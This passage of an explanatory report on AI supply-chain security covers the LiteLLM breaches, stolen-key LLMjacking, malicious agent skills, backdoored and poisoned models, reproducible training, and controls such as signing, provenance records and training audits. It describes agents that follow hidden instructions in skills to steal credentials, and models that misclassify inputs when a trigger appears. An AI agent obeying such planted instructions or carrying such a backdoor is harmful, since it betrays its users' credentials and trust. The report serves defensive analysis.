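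Publishers have a harder job, because each protection depends on some account that can switch it off. In November LiteLLM switched from a stored signing key to a method that doesn't need one. This prevents theft of the key, but in October the attacker got LiteLLM's own system to do the signing. LiteLLM also decided to cancel every token for its internal systems and suppliers, which addresses the October attack more directly.

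### What stolen AI access is worth

LiteLLM concluded that the October attacker wanted tokens for using AI models, according to Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*. The malicious code tried to read the gateway's database of provider keys, but the researchers who analysed it cautioned that this shows intent, not success. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that about four and a half hours after the code first sent out stolen data, the attacker was testing whether Amazon cloud keys gave access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models.

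Security companies call this kind of theft LLMjacking. The thieves run models on someone else's account or sell that access. Wiz tracked two companies' keys after break-ins at a platform where programmers build and host AI applications. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), somebody tested each key with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft. One key then received 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently to check that it still worked. Starting on the fourth day, the thieves sent about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, and around 90% succeeded. The other key turned up a week later with what looked like a resale group, which made about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. More than a million succeeded despite the key's restrictions. The two cases together cost over $100,000 at list prices.

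The delay gives a company that notices one strange request from an unfamiliar address days to cancel the key before the expensive use begins. However, a single request is easy to miss, and some thieves are faster. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. That is almost $2 per request, compared with about four cents in Wiz's cases. The choice of model and the length of the requests therefore affect the bill as much as the number of requests does.

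The same thief was supplying a service named Jet Night, which sells unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. Google's researchers estimate that a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and think the service can profit only by using stolen keys. Criminals have long used hijacked cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, which drains the victim's resources slowly. Stolen access to AI models can cause large losses more quickly, because a provider will answer thousands of requests a minute and charge for each. An executive at the security company Unit 42 told Business Standard (2026) that developers' accounts also often have high spending limits.

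Chinese developers allegedly copied Claude through resellers that relied largely on fraudulent accounts. There is no public evidence that these resellers obtained keys stolen through LiteLLM. But stolen keys would give them the same access, and the provider would see the requests coming from an established customer.

Credentials for whole cloud accounts may be the most damaging to lose. An API key for a chatbot lets a thief spend money, while a cloud administrator's key may also give access to stored training data, fine-tuned weights and customers' conversations. In a few organisations, the October attacker went on to list the account's users and access keys, as an intruder looking for such data would do first. No source has reported that the attacker took any weights.

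### Tools that agents install

An AI agent can install software for its user and follow instructions written by strangers. Many agents accept skills, which are packages of instructions for a particular task, such as preparing a spreadsheet. A malicious skill can contain instructions to collect the user's passwords and send them to an attacker, using the permission the agent already has to open files and use the internet.

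Zenity Labs, a security research group, found that attackers had published copies of popular AI skills under similar names on skills.sh, a public directory run by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers left the copies harmless while people installed them, then added instructions to steal cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that one family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs.

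The headline overstates the evidence. Zenity counted installs, not people, and one person may install a skill on several machines or install several skills from the same family. Some installs presumably happened while the skills were still harmless. The findings show that the attack can reach a great many computers, but Zenity could not say how many people lost credentials. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but users still have to delete the copies already on their machines.

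Agents and coding assistants can also request packages that don't exist, because models sometimes invent plausible package names when writing code. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for someone to install the package. To measure how often models invent packages, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025) and checked every recommended package against the official lists. On average, about 5% of the packages recommended by commercial models and about 22% of those recommended by open models did not exist. The models invented more than 205,000 different names.

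An invented name is useful to an attacker only if a model will invent it again. The researchers repeated some of the prompts ten times each, and 43% of the invented names came up every time. An attacker could collect these recurring names just by asking the models ordinary programming questions. But the study measured mistakes, not attacks, and its models are now several generations old, so current rates may be quite different.

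The precautions that would have stopped the LiteLLM attacks work in only some of these cases. Pinning protects someone who installed a skill while it was harmless, provided the agent doesn't update it. A three-day wait doesn't protect against an invented package name that an attacker registered months ago. A company can instead give its agents a list of approved packages and skills, but it then loses some of the convenience that led it to use agents.

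### An old kind of break-in

Neither LiteLLM compromise depended on a weakness in a model. The attackers stole credentials, published a bad update and let users install it, much as the SolarWinds intruders did in 2020. TeamPCP also targeted ordinary security tools and spread code that erased machines in Iran. In May 2026 another campaign put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main site for JavaScript software, and also compromised the French AI company Mistral's Python package. Researchers at the security company Check Point, who found two other serious flaws in LiteLLM, told ITPro that both were well-understood types of error.

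AI mostly changed what the thieves could do after the theft. They could use a stolen key to resell model access and run up a six-figure bill within hours, and a breach at one training-data supplier threatened to expose the plans of several competing labs. Malicious agent skills differ more from traditional attacks, because instructions in plain English can be enough to make an agent steal for the attacker.

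## What is different from traditional security threats, and what is not?

The LiteLLM attackers could have used much the same method to steal from a company that had never used AI. Poisoned data and backdoored models are less familiar, and two hypothetical attacks on a hospital's X-ray software show the difference. In this software, an ordinary program fetches the X-rays and displays the results, and a model decides whether each X-ray shows a tumour. One attacker adds code to the program to copy patients' records to an outside server. Another gives the model a backdoor, so that it reports a healthy lung whenever a small mark appears in the corner of the X-ray.

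| | Tampered program | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must reach | The source code, the system that builds the program, the publisher's account or the file in transit | Any of these, or the training data, some of which may come from public web pages |
| Whether inspection shows the change | Often, because an analyst can read the code and compare it with earlier versions | Seldom, because the weights don't reveal what the model will do |
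| Whether failure is visible | Accidental faults often cause a crash, but a careful attacker avoids one | Accidental and deliberate faults both tend to leave the model giving plausible answers |
| How the owner repairs it | Install a clean version and replace any stolen passwords | Return to a checkpoint from before the attack, or train again |
| How far it spreads | To everyone who installs the program or a product that includes it | To everyone who uses the model, and often to models that others make from it |
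| Who is answerable | Usually the publisher, at least at first | Possibly the data's suppliers, the original developer, the firm that adapted the model or the hospital |

Tampered programs and tampered models differ most in how they can be inspected and repaired. An analyst can search a suspect program for code that contacts outside servers and point to the lines responsible, but can't do the same with a model's weights. For some simple networks, a mathematical proof rules out any efficient test for a backdoor. A supplier who doesn't know when a model was tampered with also doesn't know which checkpoint is safe to restore.

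Weights can hide ordinary malware too. NCSC-NZ and its partner agencies warn that attackers can scatter pieces of a malicious program among a model's weights, where antivirus software may not detect them. But other code has to reassemble and run the pieces, and an analyst can find that code with the usual methods.

Assigning responsibility is a problem for both AI and ordinary software, but it can be harder for AI. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that responsibility is hard to assign when different organisations collect the data, develop the model, build it into a product and run the machines. With ordinary software, a LiteLLM user could have blamed LiteLLM after the March attack, and LiteLLM could have blamed Aqua. But a software package at least has a publisher, whereas there may be nobody to hold to account if the hospital's model learned its backdoor from a comment on a web page.

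### Rebuilding a program and retraining a model

A compiler turns source code, which people write and read, into the binary file that a computer runs. If the compiler always produces the same binary from the same source, anyone can compile the source again and compare the new file's hash with the published file's. A mismatch shows that the published file contains something the source doesn't account for. The free operating system Debian and several similar projects have spent years making their software rebuildable in this way (Hatta, 2026, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*).

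A model's training program, data and settings are its closest equivalent to source code. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that retraining from these can't confirm that a model came from them, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. This is an example of verifiability, the first of the four gaps they identify, which means that outsiders can't establish for themselves that a model is what its developer says it is.

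The weights differ because computers round. A common 32-bit number format keeps about seven significant digits, and around 100 million it can represent only every eighth whole number. The result of adding 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 therefore depends on which two numbers the computer adds first:

| Calculation | Result of the first addition | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 | 0 | 1 |
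| 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) | −99,999,999, which the computer rounds to −100,000,000 | 0 |

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processing units and then combines their partial results. The order in which it does this differs between chips and can vary between runs on the same chip. The error is usually in the last digit, far smaller than in this example. But each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a tiny difference affects every later adjustment, and the two sets of weights diverge over many thousands of steps.

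Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices, doesn't prevent this. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes training runs that shared a starting model, a seed and a way of dividing the work among GPUs, yet ended with different weights. The seed controlled the order of the data but not the order in which the GPUs combined their sums. The models were also vulnerable to different jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse. The researchers also repeated the early training of another institute's released models. They matched the initial weights exactly, but two of their repeats then differed from each other.

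An auditor who retrains a suspect model should therefore expect a mismatch even if the developer is honest. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that checking for approximate agreement instead could miss a backdoor, because an attacker can plant one with very little data. Even with a published training recipe, such as the one for Apertus, somebody with a supercomputer could get a similar model but almost certainly not one with the same hash.

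### Thompson's compiler

Clean source code never guaranteed a clean program either, because an attacker can tamper with the compiler. Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He used the compiler for the language C, which was itself written in C, so programmers made each new version by compiling its source with an older one. The attack had three steps:

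1. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised Unix's login program and made it accept a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this.
2. He added more code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into the new compiler.
3. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted the additions from the source.

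From then on, anybody who compiled the clean source got a compiler with both additions, and that compiler put the secret password into every login program it compiled. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect you from a program whose author you don't trust.

The attack takes surprisingly little code: 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, as Cox (2023) reports in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, asked Thompson for the original in 2023 and ran it in a simulator. In the 1970s, Thompson got another group at Bell Labs to copy the altered compiler. Because of a bug, it grew slightly each time it compiled itself. The group noticed this and eventually got rid of the backdoor. Half a century later, a bug in the malicious code also exposed the March attack on LiteLLM.

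Cox adds that almost nobody checks whether the programs they download match the source code, even when the source is public. But a single volunteer who rebuilds a program and finds a mismatch can warn everyone else, and volunteers can't do this for most models.

### Wheeler's answer

David A. Wheeler found a way to detect Thompson's attack by using a second compiler to check the first. In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which he presented at a conference in 2005, the test works like this:

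1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler. Its bytes differ from the suspect's, because the two compilers translate code differently, but it should behave exactly as the source describes.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler matches its source code, it follows the same instructions as the new compiler, so both must turn the same source into the same file. A backdoor that isn't in the source makes the files differ. The suspect compiler never runs while the new files are made, so it can't interfere. To escape detection, an attacker would need to have planted a matching backdoor in the second compiler too, but the defender can choose that compiler after the attack or write one for the purpose.

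According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler later proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had deliberately corrupted. Passing the test shows only that the program matches its source. The source may still contain a backdoor, but programmers can look for it by reading the source.

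Wheeler's diverse double-compiling doesn't carry over to training. It requires a compiler that gives the same output every time, whereas training normally produces different weights on each run. Using a second training program adds further differences because it rounds differently. Wheeler's second round of compiling removes such differences, since a rebuilt compiler can compile its own source. Training has no equivalent round because a retrained model can't turn its training data into new weights.

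### Training that others can replay

Training can be made reproducible, so Cesarano and Monperrus go too far in calling it "inherently non-reproducible". Hatta cites earlier work in which Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and a commercial one. Five months after Cesarano and Monperrus's paper, the company Gensyn went further with Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 processors, in a way that lets others replay any step on different hardware and get a bit-for-bit identical result.

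To do this, they made every chip add numbers in the same fixed order. They also stopped chips from combining a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so it stays the same however many chips share the work. The order of the training text is fixed in a similar way.

Gensyn published the training data, a checkpoint from every hundredth step and regular hashes of the model's state. An auditor can replay a step on a home computer, even one with an Apple chip, and compare hashes. If somebody secretly added data during that step, the hashes won't match. A hardware trojan or a flipped bit that changed the original calculation should also cause a mismatch, unless the auditor's machine makes the same error.

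Repeating all 80,957 training steps on a single H100 would take roughly three years, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors share the work. Together, the auditors need to repeat nearly every step, because an attacker could put all the poisoned documents into one. The documents in the 250-document study came to about 420,000 tokens, and a typical Open-1B step processes 4.7 million. If the auditors repeated a random 1% of the steps, they would have a 99% chance of missing the poisoned one, although a backdoor from a single step might not survive the rest of the training. If the attacker instead spread 250 documents over 250 different steps, the same audit would have only about an 8% chance of missing them all.

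The main drawback is that training took about five times as long as it would have with standard optimised software. If that ratio held, a replayable version of a $100 million run would cost $500 million. Donaghy and colleagues saved money by training on less text, and Open-1B averaged 50.1 on ten tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size trained on ten times as much text. The library that makes the arithmetic reproducible is also proprietary, so auditors have to trust Gensyn's code much as Thompson's colleagues trusted his compiler. An independent library that followed the same rules would remove that problem, because it should produce the same bits.

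Open-1B also went through only the first stage of a modern model's training. Many developers add a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which one program generates the model's answers and another adjusts the weights. The two programs often calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a way to make these probabilities identical, which removes one obstacle to replaying the reinforcement learning stage.

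A perfect replay proves that the developer used the published data, but not that the data is safe. If the data contains a backdoor, every honest replay will reproduce the backdoor. Programmers can read a compiler's source, but reading the 332 million documents in Open-1B's dataset would take one person more than 600 years at one a minute, day and night. Replayable training therefore narrows the verifiability gap a good deal for attacks by a dishonest developer or through a compromised training cluster, but hardly at all for attacks by a stranger who poisons web pages.

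### Versions, quiet faults and missing records

The other three gaps on Cesarano and Monperrus's list (versioning, observability and traceability) give less reason to treat AI as a special case.

Versioning lets an operator record an exact combination of components that work together and return to it later. Software developers do this with a lockfile, which lists the precise version of every package. AI systems have connections between components that lockfiles don't record. For example, a company's document search may use a model to convert each document into a list of numbers. If the company replaces that model without converting the documents again, the search still runs, but its results are less relevant. The provider of a hosted model can also change the model without changing its name. In one study that Cesarano and Monperrus cite, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell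 in three months from 84% to 51%, about what tossing a coin would score.

Much of this gap comes from incomplete records and from renting. Ordinary software has both problems, and any online service can change overnight. A company can specify the hash of a model it downloads, and it could also add the search model to its lockfile. Hosted models are also becoming easier to check when their weights are public. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that most finished models gave identical results when rerun with the same type of chip, software and settings, although some compressed models didn't. Someone with the same weights and set-up could therefore repeat a provider's calculation to check which model it had used. Customers of a closed model can't do this, and neither could those whose requests Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude.

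Observability means that operators can detect a change in a system's behaviour and trace it to a cause. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI fails silently, whereas traditional software produces error messages and crashes. They describe a chatbot whose answers get worse after its operator rebuilds the document index, tightens a filter and edits the standing instructions within two weeks. Monitoring shows normal speed and no errors, and nobody knows which change caused the decline.

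Small declines in quality are hard to notice. Detecting a fall in correct answers from 95% to 93%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success, requires marking about 2,200 answers from before the change and as many from after it. But the contrast with traditional software holds mainly for accidents, because a competent attacker makes sure that a tampered program doesn't crash, as Thompson did. The greater difference comes after someone becomes suspicious, because a programmer can trace a program's odd behaviour to particular lines of code.

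Traceability means being able to list everything that went into a component and everything that others made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned pictures. It recommended that, where feasible, developers stop distributing models trained on the collection, but no record showed which models those were. Software has better records, so after the March attack CryptoSlate could count the PyPI packages that depended on LiteLLM, though not everyone who had installed those packages.

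Cesarano and Monperrus attribute the problem partly to merged models having several parents, whereas they describe each step in building software as having only one. This distinction is weak because programs routinely combine hundreds of packages, as their own count of dependencies shows. The lack of records matters more, and developers have commercial and legal reasons not to say what data they used. The damage is also harder to undo. A programmer can remove a bad package and rebuild the program, but deleting pictures from a dataset does not change models already trained on them.

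### The case that AI security is mostly ordinary security

Researchers have published many attacks that use gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would affect a model's output. In a well-known example that Smith and Ingram reproduce, changes too small for a person to see made a model mistake a school bus for an ostrich. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether anyone does this outside research and concluded that "real attackers don't compute gradients".

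Attacks that use a model's gradients are hard to carry out against systems that detect network intruders. An outsider can't see the detector's weights, usually can't send it test inputs, and can change the network traffic only in ways that keep it working. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector, and that they consider simple, blind changes to the traffic more practical. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world attacks on AI and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice, and that others would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted.

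Most of the known harm to AI companies fits this view. Ding copied files, and the LiteLLM attackers stole passwords. In late 2022, according to Smith and Ingram, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI with the same name as a PyTorch component, torchtriton. The installation program installed the public copy instead of the real one, and the malicious package collected users' files and sent them to the attacker. The same trick works against software that has nothing to do with AI. But on the public record, only researchers have tampered with AI chips, flipped bits in GPU memory to sabotage models, or planted a backdoor with 250 documents.

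That record probably understates the newer attacks. Investigators can find stolen passwords when thieves offer them for sale, but a working backdoor gives its victims little to notice. NCSC-NZ and its partners say joint reporting has confirmed that attackers already poison AI training data, though they don't name a model or a victim. Smith and Ingram's claim that conventional attacks are often more practical than mathematical ones also applies only when the attacker already has access to the system, and an attacker can poison a public web page without that access.

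Some attacks specific to AI don't use gradients. Distillation, for example, copies a model by training another on its answers, which requires no gradients from the original. Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers have done this on an enormous scale. Apruzzese and colleagues' argument therefore supports giving stolen credentials priority over invisible changes to images, but it doesn't justify ignoring every attack specific to AI.

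In *Same same but also different*, Chuvakin (2025) presents Google's position that AI development is similar enough to ordinary software development for existing security measures to adapt readily, then lists three differences. AI relies on data, for which developers have less mature tools than for code. Nobody can review a model by reading it. Records of origin also matter more, because of the risk of poisoning and tampering. The third difference follows from the other two, since a buyer who can't inspect a model has to rely on its history. Chuvakin also notes that developers often train models through a series of improvised steps that they don't record in one place, so this history may not exist.

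NCSC-NZ and its partners write that most risks to AI infrastructure and hardware "mirror those found in conventional cyber systems", because the equipment is broadly similar. The evidence on counterfeit chips and Rowhammer supports this. Their statement doesn't extend to data and models, and their advice on models shows how an ordinary control can fail there. They suggest that developers release a model's components with instructions, so that users can build the model themselves and verify it with a checksum. This is sound advice for compiled programs, but a user who tried it with most of today's open models would get a mismatch even if nobody had tampered with anything.

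## Which technical controls can establish that an AI component is sound?

Most people who download a model can't check it by rebuilding it, so they must rely on evidence from others. A signature shows who released a file, a provenance record describes how the model was made, and an audit of the training can test whether that description is true. None of these shows that the model behaves well. A model can come from the right company, unchanged and with an accurate history, and still have a backdoor that a stranger planted in its training data through a public web page.

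### Signing a model

A model is usually a folder of files: the weights, often split into several parts, the tokenizer and various settings. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released free software for signing such folders in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025). A common signature format followed in June, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Developers can use their own keys, but Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends its free signing service, which works like this:

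1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the folder and lists the file names with their hashes.
2. The developer logs in, or the training system identifies itself. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity and expires soon after the program has signed the model.
3. The program signs the whole list and saves the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
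4. Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in a public log.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature and the log entry. It also confirms that the signer is the one the user expected.

The signing key expires quickly, so there is no long-lived key to steal. A company can use the public log to spot models signed in its name without permission. The log can only expose the release of such a model, and only if the company reads the log, although Sigstore suggests that it stops a rogue insider from releasing one. Checking the signer's identity is also essential, because the people who uploaded an altered model as "EleuterAI" could have validly signed it under that name.

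Some publishers have adopted signing. Nvidia has signed all its own models in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has experimented with automatically signing uploads under the uploader's account, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025). A signature protects users only if they check it, and checking lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to set up the check by hand when they download a model for serving, although an add-on for server clusters can do it.

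Publishers also sometimes sign only part of a model's release. A chat model's folder contains a template, the text that the software wraps around each user's message. An attacker who edits the template can change the model's behaviour without touching the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates such an attack on models with partly signed releases. Signing and checking the whole folder would prevent it, but the paper reports that this is rare on open sharing sites.

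### Checking a quantised copy

Many people run a quantised copy of a model, often made by a third party, instead of the weights the developer signed. The third party can sign the copy, but a backdoored copy could carry an equally valid signature. To check the copy, someone has to quantise the signed original again and compare hashes.

Quantisation is much easier to repeat than training, but repeating it requires exactly the same settings. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) looked at the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. None of the 198 that contained model weights recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation, partly because the format has no field for details of how the quantising program was compiled.

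That result measures how well publishers keep records, not whether the files can be reproduced. Using only the published information for four of the collections, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. They then supplied two missing details: a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision used for each block of weights. With these, they reproduced seven of eight quantised files exactly on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on ARM processors. One compiler setting made all the computers they tested produce the same results and raised perplexity by only 0.06%, so publishers could fix most of the problem with little loss of model quality.

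An exact match proves that the copy came from the signed original. It doesn't help if the original's developer designed it to misbehave once quantised, as in Egashira and colleagues' attack, because a correctly quantised copy then misbehaves too.

### Provenance records

For ordinary software, in-toto is a standard format for signed statements about how a file was made. A statement identifies the file by its hash and can name the build program, the inputs and the system that ran the build. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far others can trust such a statement. At its first level for builds, a record of the build only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service must sign the record. At the third, the service must also prevent the people who run a build from forging the record or accessing the signing key.

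A similar record for a model would name the training program, the starting checkpoint and the data. Chuvakin warns that adapting SLSA to AI is difficult because training takes so much time and so many resources. Developers also have to decide how much detail to record about the data. A dataset's name is easy to record but doesn't show whether an image in it has been changed, while hashing every item can require billions of entries.

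As a middle course, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends listing every data source with its exact version, origin, hashes, number of tokens and the cleaning steps applied. It also recommends protecting the record of how much each source contributes, because changing the mixture can bias a model without altering any document. For Apertus, the largest entry would be the web text published by Hugging Face. If that text later proved to be poisoned, investigators could use the list to find the models trained on it. The list doesn't show that the data is harmless, or even that the developer trained on the listed data and nothing else.

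Cesarano and Monperrus describe how an attacker could exploit this by compromising a legitimate training cluster. Suppose an intruder controls the machines on which the maker of a hospital's X-ray software trains its model. The training system records the hash of the approved dataset. The intruder's code then adds a few hundred X-rays with a small mark in the corner, all labelled healthy, to the data in memory. The hospital receives the finished model and checks it carefully:

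| The hospital's check | Result | Why the backdoored model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Do the files match the signed hashes? | Yes | The company computed the hashes after the backdoor was already in the weights |
| Did the company sign the model? | Yes | Its release system signed the finished model as usual |
| Is the signature in the public log? | Yes | The release system submitted it |
| Does the provenance record name the approved data? | Yes | The cluster recorded the dataset's hash before the intruder added anything |
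| Is the record's own signature valid? | Yes | The cluster's real record-keeping system signed it |

Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto don't solve the problem, because the hospital now has to trust the system that signs the records. LiteLLM's release process failed in much the same way in October, when it signed malicious images.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest splitting the process into parts. Cleaning data, converting files and quantising can be made repeatable, so others can check them by comparing hashes. Only training would then need other kinds of evidence. Liu and Tsai's experiment supports this approach for quantisation.

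### The AI bill of materials

A provenance record describes how a component was made, whereas an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists what a system contains. An AIBOM is mainly useful after something goes wrong, when an organisation needs to find every product that includes a bad dataset or model.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of this information is available. They started with records of 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. A tool from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, then compiled an AIBOM for each from its public page and files. Here is a sample entry for an imaginary model, with the share of the real AIBOMs that had each field filled in:

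| Field | Sample entry | Share of AIBOMs with this field |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | LungCheck 2.1 | 100% |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | 73% |
| Source code | Address of the code repository | 59% |
| Datasets | Chest X-rays from 12 hospitals, release 3 | 39% |
| Training settings | Size of each adjustment, number of passes | 25% |
| Known limitations | Not tested on children | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | May miss tumours smaller than 5 mm | 10% |
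| Intended use | Second opinion for a radiologist | 0% |

A more useful entry would also name the model that LungCheck was adapted from and give the hash of its weights.

The AIBOMs scored an average of 54.3 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 68.7. Even these scores overstate completeness, because they mostly measure whether a field contains anything. Almost every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 had one that was more than a placeholder.

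None of the nearly 98,000 records lists an intended use, probably because the tool failed to extract it, since many model pages explain what the model is for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limits may have affected the results. The study therefore measures what the tool could extract, which is less than what developers know or have published. Even so, an investigator searching these records for a dangerous dataset couldn't tell whether the 61% of models with no dataset listed had used it.

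A complete AIBOM can also be false because a developer can type anything into the fields. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, a system that writes the list during training, adds hashes and signs it. This prevents later changes and careless mistakes, but the intruder in the X-ray example would still get a valid list.

### Training inside protected hardware

Confidential-computing hardware could stop that intruder from changing the data in memory. Before training starts, attestation identifies the training program. When training ends, the protected program signs a statement linking the hashes of the data and settings to the hash of the finished model. The intruder would then have to exploit a flaw in the approved program or in the hardware's protection.

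Confidential computing now causes fairly little slowdown on one machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models with about 41 and 43 billion weights on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, with the protection on and off. Training was 10% to 13% slower with protection, entirely because the GPUs had to encrypt the data they exchanged. Answering users' requests was only about 1% to 3% slower with well-chosen settings.

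Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between machines, although large models train on many machines at once. They also assumed the security worked and measured only its overhead. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers forged reports from protected processors, which shows that this assumption can fail when an attacker can open the server. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on auditing AI training, accordingly treats hardware attestation as important but incomplete.

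### Recomputing samples of the training

Another approach lets the developer train normally and checks pieces of the work afterwards. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for companies that pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they cannot see. The provider divides the calculation into blocks of a few layers and a few training steps, saves the numbers at the edges of each block, and sends their hashes to the customer. Training a 32-layer model for 3,000 steps would produce 8,000 blocks if each block covered four layers and three steps.

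After training, the customer chooses some blocks at random. A protected area in an ordinary processor at the provider recomputes them and reports whether the results agree. Each block is small enough to fit in protected memory, and the weights never leave the provider. But different processors round differently, so the system has to accept small discrepancies, and a carefully limited change may go undetected.

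In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the model after every training step and replay about 1% of the steps. To make the fingerprint, they multiply each table of weights by a fixed random table, which condenses it into fewer numbers, and hash the result. Without fingerprints, a dishonest developer could perform every step correctly but swap in different weights between steps. The fingerprints reveal such a swap unless the new weights give the same condensed numbers, and the researchers' attempts to train a harmful model with that property failed.

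Replaying 1% of the steps usually misses poison packed into a few steps, as with Open-1B. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection when enough data is poisoned to matter, but they spread the poisoned data evenly over the training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies how to choose which steps to replay, using each step's prediction error and the size of its change to the weights. This might help against concentrated poison if the poisoned steps stand out on those measures.

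The fingerprinting system also runs its checks on the developer's own computers. In the practical version, a scrambled program signs the record, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or alter that program. Someone with full control of the machine and months to study it might be able to do so.

### Mathematical proofs and statistical tests

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or the weights, so others don't need to trust the developer's machine. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such a proof can cover every training step, showing that the developer computed each new set of weights correctly from data fixed in advance.

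Producing the proofs is extremely slow. One system that Liu and Sharma cite took up to a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights, about 1/160 the size of Open-1B. Another, cited by Jin and colleagues, added as much as 15 minutes to each token generated by a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take more than five days.

Statistical tests need fewer resources but prove less. An auditor could train the same model several times, measure how much the clean results vary, and check whether the suspect model falls within that range. However, a backdoor may change the model very little. Liu and Tsai tried a similar test on quantised models and found that ordinary differences between computers could hide random changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion. The test also missed a deliberate edit to the part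 of the model that represents individual tokens.

Other tests rely on a model briefly fitting examples unusually well just after training on them. An auditor with checkpoints from throughout training can look for this effect in the developer's declared data. But finding it doesn't rule out undeclared data, and in Liu and Sharma's experiments a test of this kind by Choi and colleagues was poor at detecting additions. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites research showing that searches for one particular document can't reliably confirm or refute that a model trained on it.

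The main demonstrations compare as follows:

| Method | Cost | Largest scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training in protected hardware | 10% to 13% slower | About 43 billion weights, eight GPUs in one machine |
| Exact replay of any step (Open-1B) | About five times the training time | 1.6 billion weights, 48 GPUs, a complete run on 400 billion tokens |
| Fingerprints and replay of 1% of steps | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2 billion weights, two GPUs |
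| Zero-knowledge proof of each step | Up to a second per step | 10 million weights |

Only Open-1B was a full-length training run of a language model. Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce its overhead, since hashing alone took about six seconds of a typical 28-second step. Protected hardware looks closest to everyday use in terms of overhead, but it still needs to be demonstrated across thousands of GPUs.

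### Matching controls to attacks

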